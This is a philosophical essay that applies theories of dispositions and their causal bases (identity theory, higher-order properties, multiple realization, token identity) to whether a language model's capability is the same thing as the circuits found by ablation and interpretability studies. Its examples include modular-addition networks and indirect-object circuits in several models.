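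McKitrick objects to a different step. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson claim that a disposition might have had another basis, and infer that something might have had the disposition without having the property that is actually its basis. McKitrick points out that this doesn't follow. Suppose that negative charge is a bare disposition, so that its basis is negative charge itself. In another possible situation, a complex structure might make things negatively charged. Negative charge would then have a different basis, but those things would still have the property that is actually its basis, because that property is negative charge.

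McKitrick adds that the claim "a disposition is necessarily identical to its causal basis" has two readings. It may mean that the disposition could not have been any property other than its actual basis, or that, in every possible situation, the disposition is whatever property is its basis there. A defender of bare dispositions can accept the first reading and reject the second, and McKitrick argues that only the second is open to the objection.

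This helps with charge but not with elasticity. A steel spring is elastic but has no polymer chains, which shows directly that elasticity can exist without them. Armstrong also needs the reading that McKitrick gives up. He thinks brittleness might have been a different microstructure, but would always have been whichever one made the glass shatter.

His best defence is therefore to deny that "elasticity" is rigid. If it is short for a description such as "the property that makes this thing spring back", it works like "the colour of British postboxes". The colour of British postboxes is red, but this is a contingent truth because the description could have fitted a different colour, even though red could not have been any other colour. Similarly, "elasticity is the property of having linked polymer chains" can be contingently true without implying that any property could have been distinct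 from itself. This answers the worry about contingent identity and blocks the objection from rigid designators at its first step. It also fits Armstrong's account, on which the word picks out the microstructure by its causal role.

Prior argued that words for properties must be rigid, because otherwise people could not identify individual objects in other possible situations. Bucknell agrees that these words are rigid but finds this argument unconvincing. As Kripke pointed out, when people ask what would have happened to a certain table, they stipulate that they are talking about that table, so they don't have to identify it by its properties.

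Lewis states a problem for the descriptive reply in *Finkish Dispositions*. On this reading, the word "fragility" would name different properties in different possible cases, and probably more than one among the fragile things that actually exist, even though fragility looks like a single property. The identity theorist then has to say what all these cases have in common. The obvious answer is that each fragile thing has some property that makes it break when struck. But having some such property is itself a property, and on the higher-order view, that property is fragility.

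Lewis accepts that a fragile glass has both properties. His analysis leaves open which of them is its fragility, but if forced to choose, he would side with Prior. The descriptive reply thus reconciles the identity theory with Kripke's logic, but the two sides still disagree, mainly about which of the two properties the word "fragility" names.

### What the theory implies for a circuit

If the identity theory is true, a language model's capability is whatever property of the model makes it succeed at the task. Researchers who found the whole basis would therefore have found the capability. Scoring the model's answers and ablating its components would be two of Armstrong's routes of access to this same property. There would be no question of how the basis produces the capability, because the two would be identical, as water and H2O are.

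A capability and its basis are more like genes and DNA than water and H2O, because a model might have had the same capability with a different basis. Training with another random seed might have produced a different circuit for the same task. On Armstrong's theory, the capability would then have been that circuit, together with whatever else the model needed to succeed.

The published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small is only part of the ability's basis. Its 26 attention heads cannot pick out "Anna" without the feedforward blocks, so the heads alone are not identical to the ability. An identity theorist would have to identify the ability with the heads and blocks together, including the way they connect.

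The circuit that helps GPT-2 small choose "Anna" in ordinary sentences apparently also causes some of the model's mistakes when an extra sentence mentions Anna again. If the ability and the tendency to make those mistakes have the same full basis, then by the identity theory they are one property under two descriptions, like copper's two conductivities. On the higher-order view, they are two dispositions with a single basis. Either way, a developer who wanted to remove the mistakes and keep the ability would have to change the basis.

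Ablation cannot show which of the three views is correct, because their defenders would all predict the same result. If researchers disable the basis and the model can no longer do the task, an identity theorist would say that they have removed the capability itself. Place would say that they have removed its cause, and a defender of the higher-order view would say that the model no longer has any property that plays the required role.

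## The view that a disposition is a higher-order property

*Three theses about dispositions* argues that every disposition has a causal basis, that no disposition is identical to its basis, and that dispositions do not cause their manifestations. The identity theory accepts the first claim but rejects the other two. The three claims leave open what a disposition is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prior and Jackson answered in later books that it is a higher-order property.

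### The argument from different bases

Besides the argument from rigid designators, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson have a simpler one about dispositions that actually have several bases. Let α be the disordered network of atoms in glass and β the lattice of ions in salt. If the identity theory is true of both materials, it leads to a contradiction:

1. Fragility is the property of having α.
2. Fragility is the property of having β.
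3. So having α and having β are the same property.
4. But glass has α and lacks β, so they are different properties.

An identity theorist could not avoid the argument by keeping only step 1, because salt lacks α and so would not be fragile. If the theorist kept only step 2, glass would not be fragile. As Bucknell notes, Hilary Putnam used the same argument in the philosophy of mind against the view that pain is a brain state. Philosophers call it multiple realization when one property has different bases. When those bases belong to different objects, as they do here, it is distinct realization.

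The argument also applies to the two small adders, since the hand-set one compares distances and the trained one detects carries. If the ability to add were identical to both mechanisms, the mechanisms would be identical to each other. An identity theorist could object that the networks have different abilities because they write their digits in opposite orders, but reversing one network's digits would remove this difference. It would take experiments to find out whether ordinary language models differ as much as these two networks do.

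### Having some property that plays the role

A property plays the fragility role in an object if that property and a blow would together cause the object to break. On the higher-order view,

x is fragile if and only if there is some property P such that x has P and P plays the fragility role in x.

On this view, fragility is the property of having some other property that would make a thing break when struck. Glass and salt have different structures, so the property that would make them break differs, but both are fragile. Other dispositions are defined by other causal roles. If Harding and Sharadin are right about capabilities, a network can add if and only if it has some property that would make it reliably give the right sum when it tries to add.

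P has to be a property other than fragility, or the definition would be circular. The higher-order view therefore assumes that dispositions have bases distinct from themselves. If an electron's charge is a bare disposition, no other property plays its role, so charge cannot be a higher-order property. The view could still be true of fragility and of a network's abilities, which do have distinct bases.

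Fragility is a property of the glass, although the term "higher-order property" may suggest a property of a property. The view is "higher-order" because its definition of fragility generalises over properties instead of naming one. A glass is fragile if it has some property that plays the fragility role, and in this glass α plays it. Playing the role is a property of α, but having something that plays it is a property of the glass. Similarly, someone with AB negative and someone with B negative share the property of having a rare blood type, even though their blood types differ and rarity itself is a property of the blood types.

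Fragility is also not the disjunctive property of having α or β or any of the other structures that make things break. An identity theorist might want to equate the two, because fragility would then have a single basis and the contradiction would not arise. But even if the list contained every structure that makes anything fragile in the actual world, a material with a new structure could be fragile without having any of them. And if the laws of nature could have been different, things with α might have bent when struck, and so had the disjunctive property without being fragile. Similarly, being able to add is not the same as using one of the methods that existing networks use for addition, since the next entry on AdderBoard might use a new one.

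Armstrong objected to disjunctive properties in general. In an example Bucknell discusses, one object has charge C but lacks mass M, and another has mass M but lacks charge C. Both have the supposed property of having charge C or mass M, but this gives them nothing in common and adds nothing to what either can do. Jaegwon Kim extends the criticism to higher-order properties. In Kim's view, the property of having some realizer or other is generally the disjunction of the realizers, and has no more unity than they do. New structures and different laws are reasons to doubt that the higher-order property is the same as the disjunction. But Kim's worry about unity remains even if they are different, because glass and salt break for unrelated reasons.

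### One word for many dispositions

The contradiction arises only if "fragility" names the same property in steps 1 and 2. John Heil denies that it does. He thinks people apply one rather imprecise word to a range of similar properties. The fragility of glass is identical to α and the fragility of salt is identical to β, but it doesn't follow that α is identical to β. Heil thinks philosophers overlook this option because they assume that every meaningful predicate corresponds to a property.

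Bucknell supports this reply with Kim's example of jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If people discovered that every green sample they had examined was jadeite, the samples would still be evidence that jadeite is green, but not that all jade is green.

Claims about how networks fail can be mistaken in the same way. If researchers tested many adders and found that most mistakes occurred in sums with long chains of carrying, they might expect the same of any network that adds. But if all the networks they tested worked digit by digit, the result would give them no reason to expect it of the hand-set adder. Some conclusions still hold across mechanisms. A courier who sees "fragile" on a box knows to handle it gently, whether it contains glass or salt crystals, and a shop could check its bills with either adder. The word "fragile" supports such inferences because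 fragile things would all break easily if struck, even if their structures are unrelated.

In *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, Mellor (2000) reaches a conclusion close to Heil's. He argues that the real properties are those that occur in laws of nature, and that things that share one resemble each other in some respect. Mass qualifies because the same property makes everything with a mass of ten kilograms behave as it does, whereas fragility does not, because different structures make different things fragile. Glass and salt are both fragile, but Mellor holds that things can be alike without sharing a corresponding property. He calls the higher-order claim "empty word-play" as it stands, but accepts it if it means only that a fragile thing has one or another of the bases, with no further property involved.

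Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a property. Lewis uses the word broadly enough to include being a club or a tub, though he allows that some properties are far more natural than others. In this broad sense, there is a property of having something that makes a thing break, and the argument from different bases works. In Mellor's stricter sense, there may be no such property for fragility to be identical with. The broad sense is enough for Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, who do not expect dispositions to cause anything.

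If Heil is right, the two adders do not share an ability, and "can add" is true of each because of a different property. We could still compare their scores on AdderBoard, just as we can compare a runner's and a cyclist's times over the same mile. But Heil's reply relies on the properties being similar, and comparing distances is not much like detecting carries. The two mechanisms are similar mainly in producing correct sums, which is exactly what the networks have in common on the higher-order view. Heil also needs some way to count abilities. The ten training runs of Pythia-160m might share one ability to identify indirect objects or have ten, depending on how finely we distinguish their mechanisms.

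### Identity restricted to a kind

Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, defends identities between mental and physical states differently. Lewis takes "pain" to mean the state that plays a certain causal role, which includes typically resulting from injury and typically causing wincing. That state may be a pattern of neural activity in humans and might be something else in hypothetical Martians. Lewis therefore restricts each identity to a kind of creature, so that pain-in-humans is one state and pain-in-Martians is another. Similarly, Paris is the capital of France and Rome is the capital of Italy, which does not imply that Paris is Rome.

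Kim also treats pain in each species as a separate property, and Bucknell applies the idea to dispositions. Sugar-solubility and salt-solubility would then be different properties, each identical to a structure that scientists could discover. Applied to networks, this approach would identify "addition in this network" with a structure in that network.

The kind must be narrow enough for its members to have the same basis, but Lewis warns against seeing differences where there are none. He imagines two calculators alike except for the position of a switch, which determines whether a carried digit goes into register A or register B. Lewis recommends saying that a state of the *selected* register plays the carrying role in both machines, rather than that a state of A plays it in one and a state of B plays it in the other.

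Attention heads are a close parallel. A layer adds up its heads' contributions, so swapping two heads within a layer changes their numbers but not what the network does. Researchers who identified a circuit only by the layer and number of each head would wrongly conclude that the rearranged network had a different circuit.

This strategy does not extend to the hand-set adder, which has nothing that corresponds to the trained network's carry detectors. Each network does have some mechanism that leads to correct sums, but having some such mechanism is the higher-order property, and an identity theorist who equated the ability with it would have given up the identity theory.

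It is also unclear which kind a network belongs to. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) discusses *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, an earlier essay in which Lewis gave four criteria for choosing the relevant population. The population should perhaps be us, since the concept of pain is ours. It should include the individual, who should preferably not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. Networks have no species, and although "all transformers" may be the most natural kind available, it includes both adders. A network is less likely to be exceptional in a narrower kind, but that kind may be no more natural than the set of all networks trained on a particular day.

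Lewis wanted a population with more than one member so that a madman could be in pain even if his pain had unusual causes and effects. *Lewisian Semantics for Restricted Type-Identities* considers such a rule, on which someone is in pain if and only if they are in a state that plays the pain role in normal members of their kind.

A rule like this has strange consequences for capabilities. Suppose that nine of ten networks add by detecting carries and the tenth by comparing distances. If the ten form a kind, the tenth lacks the property that plays the role in the kind's normal members, so by this rule it cannot add, even though it gets every sum right. Deleting the other nine networks would give it the ability, which is as odd as relieving pain by genocide, the idea in the title of *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*. An identity theorist can avoid this result by treating each trained network,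 together with its exact copies, as its own kind.

Addition in one network would then be a different property from addition in another, but the networks would still have something in common. Lewis accepts that everything in pain shares the property of being in whatever state plays the pain role for its kind. He calls this property "being in pain" and uses "pain" only for the state itself. Similarly, both networks would share the property of being able to add, while "the ability to add" would name a different mechanism in each.

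If each network is its own kind, the property that capable networks share is the one that the higher-order view calls the ability. Lewis thinks that philosophers who call the shared property "pain" believe in the right properties but misname them. For dispositions, however, *Finkish Dispositions* leans towards using "fragility" for the shared property. Identifying a disposition with its basis only within a kind therefore answers the argument from different bases, but then two models share a capability only in the sense that both are capable.

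### What a circuit discovery identifies

On the higher-order view, researchers who find the full basis of an ability have found P, the property that plays the role in that network. They have to specify the role before they can look for P. Wang and colleagues, for example, needed a measure of success at indirect object identification before they could test whether an attention head contributed to it. The name movers they found are not part of the ability's definition, and a network without them could have the ability too.

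Finding such a basis can still prove that a network has an ability, because a network with a particular property that plays the role has *some* property that plays it. Researchers could therefore discover an ability that a model never displays, such as the ability to write hate speech when the model always refuses to. Failing to find a particular circuit proves much less. Someone who looked for carry detectors in the hand-set adder would find none and might wrongly conclude that it cannot add. Similarly, a developer who knows which circuit lets one model write hate speech cannot conclude that another model is unable to write it just because it lacks that circuit.

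Researchers can also learn from studying a circuit that they were wrong about its role. The circuit in GPT-2 small, for instance, seems to pick the name that occurs once, whether or not that name is the indirect object.

Deciding how much to include in a role can be hard. Suppose a network has memorised the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. If the role is only to produce correct answers for these pairs, this network has the same ability as one that works out each sum. Someone who thinks memorising is not adding could also require correct answers for numbers that did not occur in training, which would exclude the memorising network without specifying a mechanism. Requiring the network to detect carries would exclude it too, but would also exclude the hand-set adder. The more a role specifies about how a network reaches its answers, the fewer mechanisms can play it. If only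 one mechanism could play the role, all networks with the ability would have the same basis, and the argument from different bases would no longer apply.

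## Different networks with different circuits for one capability

The argument from different bases requires at least two things that share a disposition but not a basis. The two small adders seem to qualify, but a programmer set one by hand. For research on circuits, it matters more whether ordinary training produces different mechanisms for the same ability. Researchers have studied this most closely with modular addition, a task simple enough that they can hope to explain everything a network does to solve it.

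### Adding on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face uses a modulus of 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12).

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers. At first the network only memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the other pairs right.

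By their account, the trained network arranges the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where a and b are the two inputs and w is the angle between one number and the next. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

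On a clock face, w is 30°. The number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their angles add up to 420°. That is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The score for 2 is cos 360° = 1, the scores for its neighbours 1 and 3 are about 0.87, and the score for 8, on the opposite side, is −1.

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score almost as high as the answer itself. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On one circle, successive numbers are 14 places apart, and on another they are 35. The network adds up the scores from all five, and only the right answer scores highest on every circle. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing circles from the network's scores. Removing any of the five made its errors worse, while removing all 51 other possible circles slightly improved its performance.

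### The clock and pizza algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this method the clock algorithm and reported that some networks use a different one. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention weights fixed so that every token counted equally. The clock algorithm must multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on another token, whereas fixed attention can only add the two inputs.

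Zhong and colleagues found that the networks with fixed attention take the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies on the line from the centre to 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2. The numbers 11 and 3 also add to 2, and their midpoint lies on the line from the centre to 1, which gives 2 when doubled. Pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the lines for the different sums divide the face into slices like a pizza.

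The feedforward block does the doubling. It needs only absolute values for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by recording the block's output for every possible input, without working out how the block produces it. The final score for each candidate is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

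The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first factor shrinks as the two inputs get further apart on the circle. For 8 and 6 it is about 0.87, so 2 still gets the highest score. For 8 and 2 it is zero, because their midpoint is the centre of the face, so every candidate gets the same score. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, it got 33% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91% right, and a network with ordinary attention got them all right.

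The researchers also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention, and found a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other as the share of ordinary attention increased. They suggested that networks near the switch might use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained met their criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how these networks add.

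In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a wider family of tasks, in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. Examples include modular addition and carrying out two rearrangements of five objects in succession. They concluded that networks solve all these tasks the same way, by representing each element as a matrix, multiplying the two matrices and comparing the product with each candidate answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the clock algorithm.

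But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and which ones a network learned depended on its random seed. Some networks learned more sets than others. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish weak universality, the idea that networks trained on a task follow the same general principles, from strong universality, the idea that they also have the same circuits. They found evidence against strong universality and for weak universality, though the evidence for the weak version is in dispute. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements and found a different method, which relies on cosets. One coset, for example, contains all the rearrangements that move the third object to the first place.

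### Whether clock and pizza are one algorithm

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that the clock and pizza networks are more alike than they seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. According to McCracken and colleagues, each neuron in the first hidden layer similarly responds to a range of answers that are close together on one circle, and a few circles are enough to leave only one answer. They found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

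McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections. Programmers can write breadth-first search in several ways, so even if McCracken and colleagues are right, clock and pizza circuits could still be two ways of carrying out one algorithm.

Running an abstract algorithm like this is itself a higher-order property, that of having some mechanism or other that carries out the steps. This is a problem for an identity theorist who answers the argument from different bases by saying that every network that adds modulo 59 runs the same algorithm, and that the ability is identical to the property of running it. A network that had memorised all 3,481 sums is a second problem, because it would have the ability without running the algorithm.

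Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks do not use the clock algorithm in practice. On the clock account, the network should represent the sum as a point on a circle after attention, whereas on the pizza account it should represent the midpoint between the two inputs' points, which usually lies inside the circle. The researchers examined two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type, and found midpoints in both. They then trained 703 networks of each design and found that the inputs to which the neurons responded most strongly had nearly the same distribution whether attention was fixed or ordinary.

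One of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' own measurements fits this conclusion less well. They repeated a test by Zhong and colleagues of whether slightly changing a network's representation of the first number affects the scores in the same way as slightly changing its representation of the second. It should in a pizza network, which just adds the two representations, but generally not in a clock network. The networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention were 0.78 apart on the researchers' scale, and the largest gap between any two designs was 1.35. The researchers also found that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention already depend on the sum of the inputs, as the clock algorithm predicts. These networks therefore seem to work mainly with midpoints but also do some multiplication.

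Recent surveys do not always reflect this doubt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recovered from these networks.

### Four tasks in three language models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for differences between full language models, each with about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their parameters for every token. OLMoE 1B-7B has seven billion, but its feedforward layers are divided into 64 "experts", and it uses only eight of them for any one token. The models had to do four tasks:

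- identify an indirect object, as in the sentences about Anna and Tom;
- complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year;
- continue a sequence, such as the days of the week;
- say where a person lives after reading where two people live (Xu calls this variable binding).

Xu selected groups of attention heads by what they attend to, ablated each group, and measured the change in accuracy. To check that the choice of heads mattered, Xu also ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers, using ten random draws for four of the types of group. The table gives the results for indirect objects. The first row is the intact model's accuracy, and the other rows are changes in percentage points.

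| Ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most damaging ablation was different in each model. It lowered Pythia's score by 82 points, OLMo's by 32 and OLMoE's by 18. Ablating random heads did much less damage in OLMo and OLMoE, where scores fell by an average of 6.6 and 0.5 points. These ten-draw controls did not cover the previous-token heads, whose ablation caused the 82-point drop in Pythia, so that result is the least well checked.

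Looking only at the largest effect in each column exaggerates the differences. The S-inhibition heads mattered almost equally in Pythia and OLMo, and the name movers almost equally in OLMo and OLMoE, although disabling random heads from the same layers of OLMo also caused a drop of nearly 10 points. OLMoE's low accuracy is also misleading. The model often ranked some other word above both names, but it ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of the prompts.

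In the task about years, Pythia lost 69 points when Xu ablated heads that attend to the first year. OLMo lost about one point when Xu ablated the same type of head, though its preference for later years became weaker. OLMoE lost 5 points from this ablation and 6 from the ablation of its previous-token heads. Previous-token heads were also the most important group in OLMoE for continuing sequences, where ablating them lowered its score by 58 points. Pythia and OLMo lost 38 and 81 points on sequences when Xu ablated the heads selected for that task, but ablating five random heads from the same layers lowered their scores by 21 and 58 points on average.

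Xu's main conclusion is that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same most important type of head with a similar effect. Two models can fail to match by this criterion even if they rely most on the same type of head, because the size of the effect must also be similar. In variable binding, OLMo and OLMoE both depended most on previous-token heads. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy by 32 points from 79% in OLMo and by 38 points from 91% in OLMoE, a loss of about two fifths in each case. There seems to be little reason to count these results as different. Pythia adds little to the comparison because it barely had the ability, naming the right city only 49% of the time.

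Xu also had only one trained copy of each model and acknowledges that another random seed might have given different results. The models differ in architecture or training data as well as seed, so the experiments cannot show which of these caused the differences. The ten runs of Pythia-160m showed that the seed alone can matter.

Xu found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57% of the time, while Wang and colleagues had reported 99.3% on similar sentences. This gap is another reason for caution, because it suggests that the two tests differed in a way that affected the results.

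### Is "the circuit for capability X" a malformed question?

Xu concludes that "what is the circuit for capability X" is a malformed question for models of this size, because it presupposes a single answer. Xu compares this to asking which protein is responsible for vision, when vertebrates, octopuses and insects use different ones to see.

However, a question with a false presupposition can still be well formed. Someone who asks for the capital of Scandinavia is mistaken about Scandinavia, and can correct the question by asking about Norway or Sweden. Similarly, researchers can ask for the circuit for indirect objects in OLMo 1B, which Xu's own experiments try to find. On the higher-order view, researchers should have been specifying a network all along, and nobody should expect "the circuit for addition" to refer to anything without one.

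If every network that identifies indirect objects used the same mechanism to do it, we could reasonably call that mechanism the circuit for the task, just as biologists speak of the structure of DNA without specifying whose DNA they mean. Whether networks are that similar is an empirical question, and one copy each of three models is too little evidence to answer it.

### The same capability in different training runs

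In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They used ten training runs of each size, so they could separate the effect of the seed from other differences. In one task, the model was given the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by the numbers from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. All runs of the two largest sizes learned to do this, while some runs of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times.

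Within a run, the probability of the right answer rose suddenly between one saved copy of the model and the next, and some attention heads changed at the same time. In one example, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus, one on the previous token and the other on the token to be copied. The researchers went back to the last copy that could not do the task and made 16 of its heads attend as they did in the next copy. This produced most of the improvement straight away. They got similar results for other tasks, including one involving indirect objects.

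These results suggest more uniformity than Xu's. Whatever its seed, a model that learns to repeat a sequence seems to need a way to find the earlier occurrence and a way to copy what came next. But the inserted attention patterns came from a slightly later point in the same run, so they show what that run was missing, and another run might have needed something else. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer. Inserting one run's attention patterns into another would directly test whether the two runs share a basis.

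Attention patterns are also only part of a basis, since two runs might attend to exactly the same tokens and still process them differently.

### The grain of the description

Whether two networks work in the same way depends partly on how much detail one uses to describe them. Hilary Putnam had argued that people and octopuses can both be hungry although their brains are very different. In 1999, the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied that this compares a coarse description of hunger with a fine description of the brain. A person's hunger and an octopus's also differ when described in detail, since they have different triggers and lead to different behaviour. Brains have a good deal in common if one describes them coarsely, and neuroscientists regularly identify corresponding areas in the brains of different species.

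A further experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows that whether two networks count as alike can depend on the grain of description. They gave networks 16 random binary digits, followed by 16 more that depended on them. Each later digit was 1 if an odd number of three particular earlier digits were 1. Transformers solved this by learning to attend to the right three digits. An MLP-Mixer, which has no attention heads and uses feedforward layers to combine information from different positions, learned the right connections even better. Both types of network base each answer on the same earlier digits, but they differ in how the information gets there.

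Bechtel and Mundale's reply also works quite well for the clock and pizza algorithms. Even if some networks use one and some the other, they all place numbers on circles and combine them when described coarsely. A finer description shows a difference in their abilities as well as their algorithms, because a pizza network gives lower-confidence answers when its two inputs are far apart on a circle.

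The argument about grain works less well for the two small adders. Both get every test sum right, and describing their parameters in detail doesn't make that success coarse. The grain of a test score and the grain of a circuit can't be compared on a common scale. And a description of the circuits too coarse to distinguish comparing distances from detecting carries would describe only the ability to add.

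### Relevant and irrelevant differences

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro offer a more useful test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They hold that two things realize a property differently only if they do the same job in different ways. Shapiro's favourite example is the corkscrew. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour remove corks in the same way, because colour doesn't affect how they work. So do a steel and an aluminium corkscrew of the same design, because both metals contribute only by being rigid. But a waiter's corkscrew, which uses a single lever braced against the bottle, works differently from one with two wings that the user pushes down.

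On this test, two mechanisms must differ in what enables them to do the job. Polger and Shapiro add that these differences must not simply correspond to differences in how the job gets done. For example, if one corkscrew pulls slightly deeper corks because it is slightly longer, that is ordinary variation among corkscrews.

Many differences between networks, such as the order of the heads within a layer, are like the difference in colour. The circles a network uses for modular addition are more like the choice of metal. With a prime modulus like 113, renumbering the inputs can turn a circle on which successive numbers are 14 places apart into one on which they are adjacent. McCracken and colleagues use this kind of renumbering to compare neurons. The network performs the same operations on either circle, so using different circles does not by itself mean that networks with different seeds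 realize the ability differently.

The difference between multiplying and taking absolute values is more like the difference between levers and wings, because it is a difference in the operation that produces the answer. Clock and pizza would therefore be a good example of distinct realization if trained networks used both in pure form, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that they do.

Nanda and colleagues' experiment contains a clearer example, although they did not present it as one. A copy of their network from early in training and a copy from the end both give the right answers to the roughly 3,800 pairs in the training data. The early copy has memorised the answers and doesn't use the five circles, while the late copy uses the circles to calculate them. Ordinary training produced both methods. The copies share only the ability to add those particular pairs, since the early copy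 fails on most others.

Xu's results are harder to classify because ablation measures how much a group of heads matters, not what it does. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers work at successive stages of one circuit. The three larger models might have similar circuits and differ mainly in which stage has a backup. For example, if OLMo has a second way to detect the repeated name, it could lose its previous-token heads without performing worse, even if it normally uses them just as Pythia does.

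A backup can't be the whole explanation, since it would explain why OLMoE's accuracy did not fall without its previous-token heads, but not why it rose by 26 points. Still, Polger and Shapiro's test requires knowing how the heads contribute to the answer, and Xu acknowledges not having examined what information they carry.

Researchers can test whether a difference between circuits is relevant by exchanging the circuits' parts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with circuits for copying a sequence, extracted from Pythia models using prompts with either common or rare tokens. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with only one type of prompt also helped with the others, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. To check that their methods could detect a real difference,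 they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and found two mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues could swap parts between the circuits they compared because the circuits came from the same model. A head from Pythia would not work in OLMo, because the two models represent information in the residual stream with different patterns of numbers. Running the same test on Xu's models would first require translating between those patterns.

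## Several circuits for one capability in a single network

If two networks add in different ways, the ability to add cannot be identical to both mechanisms. Stephen Mumford therefore equates dispositions with their bases one object at a time. He distinguishes a type, which is a property in general, from its tokens, which are particular objects' instances of it. Elasticity is a type, and one rubber band's elasticity is a token of it. On Mumford's token identity theory, the rubber band's elasticity is the same thing as its having linked polymer chains, and a steel spring's elasticity is the same thing as its having a certain crystal lattice.

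This seems to avoid the contradiction about glass and salt. The fragility of a particular glass and the fragility of a particular salt crystal are two tokens, so each can be identical to a different structure. Mumford can also keep the argument from causal roles by applying it to tokens, since the chains in this band do whatever this band's elasticity does. Unlike Lewis, who restricts each identity to a kind of creature, Mumford doesn't have to decide which kind a network belongs to. The hand-set adder's ability would be identical to its own way of comparing distances, and the trained adder's to its own way of detecting carries.

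### Whether two properties can share an instance

Mumford still thinks that elasticity and having polymer chains are different properties, so the band's elasticity must be an instance of both. Ryder objects in *Critical Notice of Stephen Mumford’s Dispositions* that two different properties cannot share an instance.

Ryder's argument relies on the principle that a property is the same in everything that has it. If so, the band's and the spring's elasticity, considered as instances of elasticity, must be exactly alike. But on Mumford's theory, the band's elasticity is identical to its having polymer chains, and the spring's is identical to its having a lattice. Having chains and having a lattice would then be exactly alike too, which they are not. Ryder adds that Elizabeth Prior had raised a similar objection and that Mumford seems to have misinterpreted it.

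Token identity also still has the awkward result that copper's two conductivities are identical. In Ryder's example, one structure makes something both dissolve in water and taste sweet, so on this view its solubility is identical to its sweetness.

A defender of Mumford could reply that the band's elasticity and the spring's are alike in what the objects do after stretching but different in how they do it. But then elasticity is a class of instances that resemble one another in a certain way, rather than a single thing fully present in both objects. Paterson has some sympathy for this picture, but points out that it removes the shared property that was supposed to have many bases, and so removes the problem that token identity was meant to solve.

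Ryder's own remedy is that the band has one property, which can be described either as elasticity or as having polymer chains. The word "elastic" would then describe a different property in the spring. This is close to Heil's view that "fragility" names one property in glass and another in salt, and it has the same drawback, since the band and the spring no longer share a property called elasticity.

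### A vial with two poisons

Paterson argues that token identity fails even if properties can share instances, because a single object can have more than one basis for a disposition.

One basis might replace another over time. If the poison in a vial gradually decays into a different poison, the vial's contents could be deadly for one reason on Monday and another on Friday. A network can change like this during training, as the one studied by Nanda and colleagues did when it went from memorising sums to calculating them. Mumford could reply that Monday's poisonousness and Friday's are different tokens, each identical to the vial's basis at the time. Paterson accepts that this reply has some force.

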